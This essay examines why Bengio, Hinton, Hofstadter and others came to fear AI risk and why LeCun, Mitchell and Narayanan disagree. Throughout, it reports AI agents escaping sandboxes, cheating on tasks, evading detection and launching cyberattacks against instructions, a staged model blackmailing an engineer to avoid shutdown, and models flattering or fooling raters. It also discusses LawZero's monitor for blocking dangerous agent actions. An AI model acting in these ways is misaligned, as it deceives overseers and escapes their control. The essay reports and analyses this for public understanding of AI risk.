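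Bengio was right that agents were coming. At a February 2026 panel on the International AI Safety Report, he named the rapid rise of agents that can work for extended periods as a major change since 2025, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). But it was mainly AI companies, not hobbyists running models in loops, that turned models into agents, and they did so deliberately. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio describes how developers now train models by trial and error to use software and complete tasks.

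He then read more of the safety literature and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable and so guarantee humanity's safety. This was correct, but it is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, since people live with many technologies whose safety nobody can guarantee. The danger depends on how likely a failure is and whether society could contain it.

The FAQ breaks that question into four statements, all of which assume no relevant change in regulation:

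- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if so, someone on Earth will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** if A is true, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** even then, existing defences will protect us.

Bengio combines their probabilities like this:

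risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, treating them as independent. Bengio invited readers to fill in their own numbers. The ones below are invented, to show how the formula behaves:

| | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | P(D) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful reader | 10% | 50% | 10% | 99% | 0.06% |
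| Undecided reader | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% | 5% |
| Worried reader | 80% | 99% | 80% | 30% | 56% |

The three readers disagree mostly because of A and D. B makes little difference, because with eight billion people and a system that any midsize company could afford, it is hard to argue that nobody would try. Even the doubtful reader's low figures for B and C cut the risk only by about half. Since nobody knows the right values, Bengio recommends averaging the result over many people's answers. For these three readers the average is 20%, but more than nine-tenths of it comes from the worried one, so a panel can produce a high average even when most of its members see little risk.

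D is also slanted towards worry, because it counts only *existing* defences. If AI improves, defenders will have better AI too. Bengio agrees that safe systems could help fight dangerous ones. He most fears a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm, scales it up with computing power that is already available, and gets a system far ahead of everyone else's. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether progress is gradual enough for defenders to keep up.

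The last part of Bengio's argument is precaution. He cites a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi about what it meant to be conservative. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought a careful scientist should play it down. Szilard thought a careful person should assume it would happen and prepare. Bengio argues that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but decision-makers have to act before the evidence is complete.

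That is sensible, but it leaves open which precaution to take. Szilard feared a German bomb, so he helped persuade the American government to look into building one. Companies that say they must stay ahead of less careful rivals also think they are being cautious. Bengio proposed monitoring, licensing and audits, along with limits on access to superhuman systems that nobody had shown to be safe. He granted that such limits would take away some freedom and might leave fewer good systems to fight a bad one.

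Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023, and Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* quotes him as saying that he probably wouldn't have signed it a year earlier.

### Why it was hard to accept

In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio denies saying this. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities on being useful to society. He wrote that year that people want to think of themselves as good, so they brush aside the idea that their work could be terribly destructive or find a comforting argument against it. He also wrote about his grandson, then 20 months old, and said that some days he wished he could go back to not thinking about any of this.

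Bengio wrote that cognitive biases were "most likely still involved" in his own thinking, and he asked people on both sides who had taken strong positions to examine the emotions behind their certainty. He objected both to expressing certainty of doom and to ridiculing other people's fears as science fiction. He proposed giving some weight to every view that fits the facts, including views one dislikes.

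Bengio has since become harsher about his earlier self. In 2023 he mostly described his old beliefs as reasonable ones that turned out to be wrong. In an October 2026 open letter for the publication Transformer, Bengio (2026) says he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Both accounts can be true, but he addressed the letter to AI company staff whom he wanted to resign, and it suited his purpose to describe his old situation as similar to theirs.

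None of this shows who is right about the risk. Researchers have a motive to dismiss the danger if their careers depend on building AI, and to keep finding it if they have staked their reputations on warning about it. Having a grandchild gives Bengio a reason to care about the outcome but doesn't affect how likely it is. He told TIME in 2023 that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other. That makes it less likely that one persuaded the other, but they had watched the same systems improve and had similar professional backgrounds.

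### The reaction at Mila

In *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023), an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bengio described how his colleagues had responded. He said the most frequent reaction at Mila came from people worried mainly about current harms, such as discrimination and violations of human rights. They feared that talk of "science-fiction-sounding risks" would draw attention away from existing injustices, including the concentration of power, the lack of diversity, and the weak voice of minorities and of people in other countries affected by the technology.

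Bengio had once made a similar remark about science fiction. By 2023 his colleagues were raising a different objection, about where attention should go, which someone could hold while believing the long-term danger was real. This account of their views comes from Bengio, who ran the institute, and some of them may have been blunter with each other. He did not say how many of them objected.

Bengio doesn't accept that the two concerns compete. He told TIME in 2024 that he had been an advocate on human rights and AI for much longer than he had been talking about existential risk, and he compared working on both to adapting to climate change while reducing emissions. His record supports his claim of longer advocacy on human rights. The FAQ also begins with discrimination and with the small, mostly white and male group that controls AI development, and it proposes regulation that covers every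 kind of harm, with human rights at its core. The climate comparison answers the suspicion that he had stopped caring about discrimination, but it is a weaker answer to colleagues who were worried about attention, since a government that pursues both adaptation and emissions cuts still has to divide its budget between them.

### The Safety Report and LawZero

In June 2023 Bengio said at a debate in Toronto that he would "reorient" his research towards safe applications in areas such as health care and the environment, as The Logic's *Yoshua Bengio to focus on safe applications for AI* reports. That would have kept him from contributing to harmful AI without making anyone else's systems safer, and he soon took on more than that.

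In November 2023 he was chosen to chair what became the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of what scientists know about advanced AI and its dangers. According to TIME, the 2024 edition involved 75 experts and 30 nations and covered risks from bias to loss of control. This range reflected his claim that the two belong together. Chairing the report also required him to represent disagreement fairly, and at the February 2026 panel he stressed how much uncertainty remained. He now also co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

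In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The lab plans to build what he calls "Scientist AI". *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) describes a system trained to understand the world rather than act in it. It would give truthful answers with explicit probabilities. It would have no goals of its own and would not be rewarded for pleasing or persuading its users, so it should have no reason to deceive them.

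Such a system could help scientists. It could also monitor other companies' agents and block any planned action it assessed as too dangerous. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero published a formal safety case for this kind of monitor in July 2026. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose.

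The plan addresses what Bengio sees as the root of the problem, because a system without goals has no reason to resist shutdown. But his warning about chatbots applies to it too, because anyone can turn an honest predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some end and carrying out the answer. A monitor also has to predict the results of an agent's plans about as well as the agent does, or it may miss a harmful one. Bengio concedes that people could misuse even a safe method, which he gave as a reason for appointing a board that includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

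### Bengio's views in 2026

In January 2026, three years after he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem, Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". He said he was very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, but admitted that few others who work on catastrophic risk share this view. His advice about self-serving beliefs also applies here, since the solution he had become confident in was his own.

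Within days, Bengio warned in Davos that AI could become a weapon of mass destruction and that laboratories were seeing systems resist being shut down (Sharma, 2026, *Godfather of AI Yoshua Bengio warns that AI 'could become' a weapon*). These warnings were compatible with his increased confidence that a safe design exists, because he still saw the companies building something else.

A series of incidents that summer sharpened his warnings. Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September that agents from leading companies had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched coordinated cyberattacks, all against instructions. He could now cite cases in which control had failed, whereas his argument in 2023 had rested on the lack of any guarantee of control.

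He had offered an explanation twelve days earlier in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Models first learn to imitate text written by people pursuing their own goals. Trial-and-error training then rewards them for correct answers, finished tasks and behaviour that human raters approve of. The raters' approval is a faulty proxy, like points in the boat race, because a model can flatter or fool them. Bengio attributes signs of self-preservation partly to instrumental convergence and partly to imitation of human writing. He expects the misbehaviour to worsen as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

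He presents these as hypotheses. An agent that resists shutdown because it is copying human stories about survival may look just like one that has worked out that survival is useful. The difference matters because better-chosen training text might fix only the first.

Bengio told AFP that month that humanity was "losing control" of AI (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called on governments at the Security Council to license the most advanced systems as they license nuclear power. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports his view that serious danger requires a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it and an environment that lets the system act. If capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, he said, it is "almost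 certain" that some AIs will be smart enough to get through our defences.

His view of the companies has hardened most. In January he spoke of leaders who shared his concerns but felt they had to stay at the frontier. In his October letter for Transformer, he rejected their argument that they must get there before China or each other, doubted that regulation would arrive in time, and told employees who put safety first to leave. He also wrote that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI that stays under human control. Canada and Germany had just committed CAN$300 million to LawZero, and he said there was a plan to secure billions more. He told the people he was trying to recruit that LawZero and others like it lacked time and staff.

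## What changed the minds of Geoffrey Hinton and others?

Bengio took one step of his argument, that digital hardware has an advantage, from a talk by Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had arrived at this idea while trying to make computers more like brains.

Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades when most researchers thought them mildly interesting at best. He joined Google in 2013, when it bought his three-person company for $44 million. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) reports that Hinton used to think the work might succeed in a century, after his death. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that the film's murderous AI was a neural network, because it meant someone thought the technology was promising.

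### Computers that would have to go to school

A digital computer stores a network's *weights*, the connection strengths that training adjusts, as numbers. In a brain, the strength of a connection is a physical property of the connection itself. In his last years at Google, Hinton tried to design chips that worked more like a brain, with each weight held as a conductance, which is how easily a component lets current through. He told Rothman that this could cut a system's power use from a megawatt to thirty watts.

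Digital chips use so much power partly because they have to behave identically. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises his explanation that high energy and precise manufacture allow exactly the same computation to run on different hardware. Analog chips save energy by giving up this uniformity. No two are quite alike, and a network that learns on one comes to rely on that chip's quirks.

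In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) calls this kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. The only way to save it is distillation, which means training a newer machine to imitate the old one's outputs. Hinton compares this to an art teacher who says that a painting is a Titian but has a lot in common with a Raphael. This teaches the pupil more than the right answer alone would, because it also shows which wrong answers are close, but Hinton still describes education as slow and painful.

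nbaradar, in *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page of notes on his interviews, quotes his answer when someone asked why he had changed his mind: "It was because of the research I was doing at Google." He had long thought computer models less powerful than the brain, according to MIT Sloan, and had set out to copy the brain's design. The work showed him what the design cost.

### What copies can share

Large networks usually learn like this:

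1. Developers make many copies of one network, all with the same weights.
2. Each copy works through a different part of the data.
3. For every weight, each copy calculates a *gradient*, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect its errors.
4. The copies average their gradients and all make the same change.

With N copies, whose gradients for a given weight are g₁ to g_N, the rule in its simplest form is:

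new weight = old weight − step size × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) ÷ N

The copies stay identical, and each has now learned from data that only the others saw. People can't do this because a connection in one brain has no exact counterpart in another.

Hinton made a version of Bengio's comparison with speech in a July 2025 interview, which Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) transcribes. He said that a sentence carries about 100 bits, while copies of a network with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits. Even at one bit per weight, a single exchange carries as much information as ten billion sentences.

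Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each spend a day studying a different subject and then pool what they have learned. Ideally, every copy now has the benefit of 10,000 days of study, or about 27 years. If 10,000 people did the same and each gave the others a one-hour talk, hearing all the talks would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Each listener would then have only an hour's summary of each subject.

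Hinton claims a smaller advantage for digital systems on the measures that matter more. The raw exchange between digital copies is ten billion times larger, but in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* he called them "millions of times" more efficient at sharing, and said that large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. This decrease makes sense because much of what the copies exchange is noise or duplicates what other copies found, though a thousandfold advantage in knowledge would still be very large.

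Hinton also argued that AI models might have a better way of learning than the brain. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, according to TIME. If a model with a trillion weights knows a thousand times more than a person, it holds 100,000 times more knowledge per connection.

This comparison is less fair than the one about sharing. A life of 80 years lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain has around 40,000 connections for every second it will live, and it makes efficient use of that limited experience. A language model makes efficient use of its connections instead, since it has few of them for the amount of text it processes. Andrew Ng's old complaint that machines need far more text than people do still applies. Digital intelligence is clearly better for an owner who can afford thousands of machines and enough data to make full use of them, but that doesn't make it better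 at learning from little data.

### Why the argument mattered in 2023

Digital computers could already copy weights in 1985. But Hinton says the networks of earlier decades "just couldn't do anything better than a child could", so they had little knowledge to share, and their ability to share it well wasn't alarming. His research can therefore explain why he thought digital systems had an advantage, but not, by itself, why he changed his mind when he did.

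Growth in computing power is part of the explanation. Hinton told Rothman that sceptics in the 1970s had assumed computers might get a thousand times faster, but not a billion times. He estimated that if he had started a program in 1985 on a fast research computer and left it running until 2023, the best AI hardware of 2023 could catch up in less than a second. Thirty-eight years is about 1.2 billion seconds, so his estimate implies a speedup of more than a billion times.

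What language models could do also helped change Hinton's mind. He had replied to an interview request with one line, "Fox News is an oxy moron," and he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It said the sentence implied that Fox was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space after "oxy", ChatGPT amazed him by explaining that the sentence also implied Fox was as addictive as the painkiller OxyContin.

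This was one joke, and he had given the model a hint. His general argument is that a system can't become really good at predicting the next word without understanding what the text says. That shows why understanding would help a model, but not how much understanding training produces, and in 2023 a sceptic could reasonably say that models relied mostly on shallow patterns. That position is much weaker now that models are producing new mathematics, which they can't have copied from anyone.

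Hinton told MIT Technology Review, "I have suddenly switched my views" (Fortune, 2023). He had changed his mind about whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and how soon. His main reason for thinking that such machines would be dangerous was instrumental convergence, the older idea that more control helps with almost any goal. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton made the same case in September 2026. Hinton has also credited Roger Grosse, a computer scientist in Toronto, with convincing him that the risk from superintelligence was serious.

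The two halves of Hinton's case are separate. Efficient sharing makes a system more capable, but it is not evidence about the system's goals. Developers can also send a safety fix to every copy as fast as the copies can spread a fault.

### Leaving Google

The New York Times announced Hinton's departure in early May 2023, ten minutes before Lazarus (2023) interviewed him for *The godfather of AI*. Hinton, who was 75, said he hadn't been able to sleep for months. He told reporters he had left so that he could speak freely.

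Hinton has described other dangers as more pressing than AI takeover. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that his immediate concern was a flood of fake text, pictures and videos. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, a later interview with Zhao, he said that risks from people misusing AI were "more urgent", but that he had wanted to warn about takeover because people didn't seem to understand it.

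Hinton had not previously made discrimination a public cause. In *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, said she was upset that he hadn't spoken out during his decade of influence at the company.

Hinton didn't have a remedy either. He declined to sign the pause letter because "China's not going to stop developing it for six months". When Rothman asked what people should do, he said he didn't know. TIME reported that he regretted helping to create the technology, but Rothman reports that he has no regrets and that he answered one journalist's question with a link to Édith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien". He may have given different answers at different times.

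Hinton has since become more of a campaigner. He briefed US senators on 16 September 2026. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

### Hinton's odds

Hinton has been answering whether AI will wipe out humanity since before he left Google. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his September 2026 answer, which he gave in a BBC interview.

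| Date | Chance that AI wipes out humanity | Period |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | "It's not inconceivable" | None given |
| July 2025 | About 20% | 20 years |
| September 2026 | 10% seems not unreasonable, and 1% would be silly | 10 years |
| October 2026 (his standing figure) | 10–20% | The coming decades |

The BBC had asked Hinton about an estimate by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and who put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Hinton's own estimate was barely more hopeful in 2026 than in 2025, because the new figure covered half as many years. If the risk were the same every year, 20% over 20 years would be about 1.1% a year, and 10% over 10 years would be about 1.0%.

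Hinton told the BBC that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. He has misjudged timing before. In 2016 he predicted that AI would be reading most medical images within about five years, and he now says he was wrong by about a factor of three. He blames this partly on the conservatism of doctors, which shows that a system's abilities can arrive years before their effects on the world.

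Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said in September 2026 that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton more or less agrees. He had called such numbers "just gut feelings" the year before, and he told the BBC that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. But he replied to Huang that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

The bus analogy is a good reply to someone who wants precise odds before taking any precautions. It is less helpful for deciding which precautions to take. A passenger can wait for the next bus, but Hinton told Rothman that nobody would halt AI, since it is too useful and countries are competing to build it.

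### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds and self-reference that drew many people into AI. In it he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Specialised chess programs later proved him wrong. He still thought machines could match people in principle, but he considered the prospect too remote to worry about.

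As late as June 2022, Hofstadter and David Bender published examples in The Economist of GPT-3 answering nonsensical questions as if they made sense. When asked when the Golden Gate Bridge made its second trip across Egypt, it answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 did not understand what it was saying.

A year later he told an interviewer that he found AI terrifying. "I think about it practically all the time, every single day," he said (quoted in Matuschak, 2023, *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*). He had believed these networks were too simple in design to produce anything like thought, and their performance undermined beliefs about the mind that he had held for most of his life.

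Hofstadter mostly feared that machines would soon eclipse people, which could happen even if the machines did exactly what their owners wanted. He did not take up alignment research. His case is good evidence of how badly language models could surprise an expert, and it doesn't depend on his memory because he had published his low opinion of GPT-3.

### Samuel Bowman and Scott Aaronson

Bowman, a professor at New York University who studies how to test language models, had worked on bias. He co-wrote *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two nearly identical sentences. He also co-wrote *BBQ* (2021), which tests whether a model falls back on a stereotype when a passage doesn't contain enough information to answer a question.

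In the same month as *BBQ*, he released *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, in which he argued that researchers trying to resist hype had begun to understate what language models could do, often by citing failures of older systems. He thought this could leave people unprepared for the harms of better systems, including long-term risks. In 2022 he started an alignment research group at his university, went to work at Anthropic, and published an essay urging his colleagues to engage with AI safety. He pointed to the speed of progress and the lack of reliable ways to control very capable systems.

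Of these researchers, Bowman comes closest to being a bias researcher who changed priorities, though bias was only part of his earlier work. He had not decided that bias was unimportant. His skills carried over, since testing for stereotypes and testing for deception both involve looking for behaviour that nobody asked the model for.

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas, had known people who worried about superintelligence since the 2000s. He didn't think they were foolish, but like Ng, he couldn't see what useful work anyone could do. In his November 2022 talk, he said that a field needs either experiments or a mathematical theory to show researchers when they are wrong. Language models had finally made experiments possible. OpenAI invited him to spend a year on safety, and he accepted in June 2022.

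One of his main projects there was a watermark for AI-generated text. The model would use a secret key to choose among likely next words, so that the text looked ordinary to readers but anyone with the key could detect the pattern. A watermark helps catch cheating and propaganda, which are present harms. In March 2023 he published an essay, "Why am I not terrified of AI?" He had changed what he worked on because the problem had become tractable, but he had not come to share Hinton's or Hofstadter's alarm.

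Both men moved before ChatGPT came out. For researchers who already followed language models closely, the earlier systems had been enough.

### Laura Weidinger

Weidinger's case shows how easily signing a statement can be mistaken for changing one's mind. At DeepMind in 2021, she led a widely cited taxonomy of harms from language models. Its six areas included discrimination, misinformation, malicious use and environmental damage, but not loss of control. In July 2026 she signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which employees of AI companies ask for the means to slow automated AI development.

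Her comment on it begins with the condition "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". She then objects to a "mindless race" without assurances on governance, safety or service to the public interest. Someone who cared only about present harms could have written that in 2021. She may have changed her priorities, or she may think slower development would help with the harms she has always studied.

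Two of her colleagues at Google do describe being surprised. Stephanie Chan writes that AI has repeatedly advanced faster than she expected, even as she kept revising her predictions. Matthew Rahtz calls the recent pace "a shock", even after three years of testing what models can do. But in these comments, neither says what they used to think about alignment.

### Comparing the causes

| Person | Earlier view | Trigger | Main argument | What the person then did |
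|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Success might be a century away, and brains were better than computers | Analog computing research and ChatGPT | Digital copies share knowledge far better than people can | Left Google and began to warn the public |
| Hofstadter | Human-level AI was possible but remote | The performance of language models | Machines may soon eclipse people | Spoke about his fears, without joining alignment research |
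| Bowman | Studied language models, including their biases | Fast progress that colleagues played down | Nobody can reliably control much more capable systems | Started an alignment group and joined Anthropic |
| Aaronson | The worry was reasonable but gave researchers nothing to do | Usable language models and OpenAI's invitation | Experiments can now correct mistaken ideas about safety | Worked on safety at OpenAI |
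| Weidinger | Studied social harms of language models | None stated | A race without assurances is dangerous | Signed a statement on slowing AI development |

Testimony is better evidence for surprise at AI capabilities than for any other cause, because people know what they didn't expect. Hofstadter's earlier opinion is also on record, with a date. But experts who were surprised had made a wrong forecast, and their next one may also be wrong.

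Hinton is the only one for whom new arguments clearly played a part, although Aaronson had a new reason to think research would be productive. Anyone can check Hinton's argument without trusting his memory. It is harder to tell whether the argument influenced him as much as he says, because language models impressed him at about the same time.

Evidence of misaligned behaviour can't have caused most of these changes, because it came too late. In 2025 Hinton cited a staged test in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown, and in October 2026 he pointed to rogue agents that communicated with each other. These incidents gave him better evidence for a view he had held since 2023. OpenAI's boat-racing agent had shown the basic problem in 2016, but it didn't change the minds of any of the people in the table.

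Some of these cases show social influence. Hinton credits Grosse, OpenAI recruited Aaronson, and Bengio borrowed from Hinton's talk, so Hinton and Bengio, the two most famous converts, did not reach their views entirely independently. People can report who gave them an argument much more easily than they can say whether they would have accepted it from someone less eminent, or after their friends had stopped worrying.

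What people gained and lost is better evidence of career incentives than what they say about their motives. By that measure, no single incentive fits all four researchers. Bowman and Aaronson took jobs at companies that build the technology. Hinton left one, though he was 75 and had already sold a company, so he could afford to. Hofstadter had no obvious professional reason to announce that his lifelong beliefs were collapsing.

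Incentives also affect what people are willing to say. Coxon, who resigned shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose measured words for the press and express fear in private. Krueger described a similar silence a decade earlier, when researchers risked looking foolish if they mentioned extinction. If both are right, a researcher may have begun to worry years before speaking up.

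## Why do other leading researchers remain unpersuaded?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, watched the same language models improve. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026, after a summer of incidents with rogue AI agents, he was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Three days later, Libération published an interview with Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer from Berkeley. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) reports that he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term".

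Jordan and LeCun also harshly criticized the people who worry about AI risk. Jordan described young company staff who have never built a real product and who know that resigning will get them attention. LeCun blamed effective altruism, which he called "super toxic". These criticisms don't explain why Hinton and Bengio, who spent their careers building AI, are worried, and LeCun has better arguments about the technology itself.

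### What language models lack

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to co-found AMI Labs. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question" that machines will one day match people in every domain. But he doesn't think those machines will be language models.

A language model can give a probability to each possible next word because there are only so many words. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and earlier frames don't contain enough information to predict every detail of later ones. LeCun therefore wants systems that predict an abstract summary of the scene and ignore the unpredictable details. Physicists do something similar when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature without tracking each molecule.

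He also thinks an intelligent system needs a *world model*, which predicts what an action will do:

next state = f(current state, action)

With a good f, a system can imagine several sequences of actions, predict where each would lead, and pick the one that ends closest to its goal. A pure language model produces one word after another without this search. Developers train it on expert answers to common questions, but people can always ask unusual questions that nobody prepared it for. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes LeCun as warning, much as Bengio might, that agents that can't predict the consequences of their actions "might be dangerous".

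Recent progress has weakened part of this critique. In 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun said language models could not think at length about hard problems as people do. Models now work on problems for hours and prove new theorems. LeCun explains this by saying that some of these systems are "no longer pure" language models, because they generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best, which he calls a primitive kind of search. He was right that search would help, but if developers can add it to a language model, its absence was never a strong reason to expect a long wait.

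LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October that current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software, according to the Korean news site iNews24. These are large exceptions, since AI systems are themselves software. His argument about the physical world is stronger. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him in summer 2026 calling language models "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data. He also points to the lack of domestic robots, though an AI system doesn't need physical skills to break into a computer network.

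Many researchers share his doubts about scaling. In a 475-person survey that AAAI published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI. People can hold this view and still worry about long-term risk, since Bengio's concern doesn't depend on scaling either.

Timelines don't explain LeCun's disagreement with Bengio either. According to the 2025 Digital Watch summary, LeCun was optimistic about human-level AI within five to ten years, which is within Bengio's range of 2028 to 2043. He sounded more cautious at Brown in April 2026, when he said people might "at the very best" be convinced within five years that they were on a good path. He expects the industry to recognise by early 2027 that it needs a new approach, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs*. He has a stake in that prediction,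 because AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build world models.

### Goals with guardrails

The larger disagreement is about whether people can give a very capable system goals that stay safe. LeCun wants AI that is safe "by design not by fine-tuning", in words that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. His proposed system would plan with its world model while obeying built-in guardrails. In simple form:

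choose the actions whose predicted result best achieves the task, among those predicted to break no guardrail

A robot fetching coffee, for example, would reject any route on which it predicted it would knock someone over. LeCun's system would check every plan this way before acting, which is an advantage over today's chatbots. Their training gives them a habit of refusing, which a clever prompt may get around.

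But someone has to define the guardrails, and a planner that searches hard for the best permitted plan will tend to find whatever the definition left out. OpenAI's boat found a gap like this in its scoring system. The check also fails if the world model doesn't predict the harm. Bengio told Goldman that systems that optimise for outcomes can develop hidden objectives and learn to mislead people, which is why he plans an AI without goals.

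LeCun compares AI to cars and aircraft, which became safe through repeated refinement. He doesn't claim that engineers will get AI right the first time. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him as saying that small mistakes may hurt some people "but will not wipe out humanity". In Seoul he also argued that because AI improves gradually in many fields, no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take control.

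LeCun and Bengio disagree mainly about whether people could correct faults in advanced AI as they do in aircraft. An airline can ground its fleet after a crash, and the aircraft can't hide the fault or resist. Bengio fears that a sufficiently capable AI system might hide its faults and resist being shut down. Gradual progress makes LeCun's position more plausible because faults would appear first in weaker systems, but only if companies respond to them.

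LeCun and Bengio interpret the summer's incidents differently. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Bengio told the Security Council that agents had acted against instructions. These descriptions can both be true if an agent pursues its assigned task using means its owners forbade, but that is also a fair description of reward hacking. If LeCun is right about the sandboxes, better engineering would have stopped these agents, but it is less reassuring that a leading company hadn't done that engineering.

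### One quantity or many

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, was once Hofstadter's doctoral student, but she doesn't share his alarm. When Riley interviewed her in March for *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026), she agreed with LeCun that human intelligence isn't very general, and said that what generality people do have comes more from living among others than from their individual minds. She doesn't think language models yet have the world models needed to deal with novelty.

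Hinton speaks of machines becoming more intelligent than people, as if both were on one scale. This way of stating the threat is weaker if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, because a machine can then be far better than people at some and worse at others. LeCun points out that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess, and nobody fears it.

Hinton's argument can hold without the single scale. A system that was superhuman at hacking, persuasion and planning could be very dangerous even if it was very bad at plumbing. Mitchell's point about society could also undermine her conclusion. If people owe their generality to what they learn from each other, then copies of a network that can pool everything they learn have an advantage in that kind of learning too.

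She also objects to how people talk about AI. She told Riley that many describe these systems as sentient, devious and scheming, that politicians base policy on these descriptions, and that science fiction has primed everyone to take extreme scenarios too seriously. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she regards AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" that researchers don't yet know how to measure. She wants them to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals.

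Her cautionary tale is about Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. A psychologist found that the horse was watching for tiny changes in the questioner's posture and usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

That kind of explanation is hard to apply to new mathematics, since nobody knew the proofs beforehand, but it is more useful for assessing claims about motives. A model that resists shutdown in a staged test may be following cues in the scenario. The kind of experiments Mitchell recommends could check for that, and could help distinguish between the two causes Bengio proposes, imitation of human writing and instrumental convergence.

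Mitchell does have concerns about AI. She cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who worried in the 1960s and 1970s that people would trust machines too much and give up control to them. People could lose control this way without any scheming by the machines. She also sees the polarisation among researchers as a sign of how uncertain the subject is.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make the argument that depends least on what AI can't do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they objected to treating AI as a separate species and called it "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable,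 and that readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood their view.

Their central claim is that human institutions set the pace. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use medicine as an example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years. A standard formula for bottlenecks shows how much this matters:

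overall speedup = 1 ÷ (share of time AI doesn't affect + share it does affect ÷ speedup of that share)

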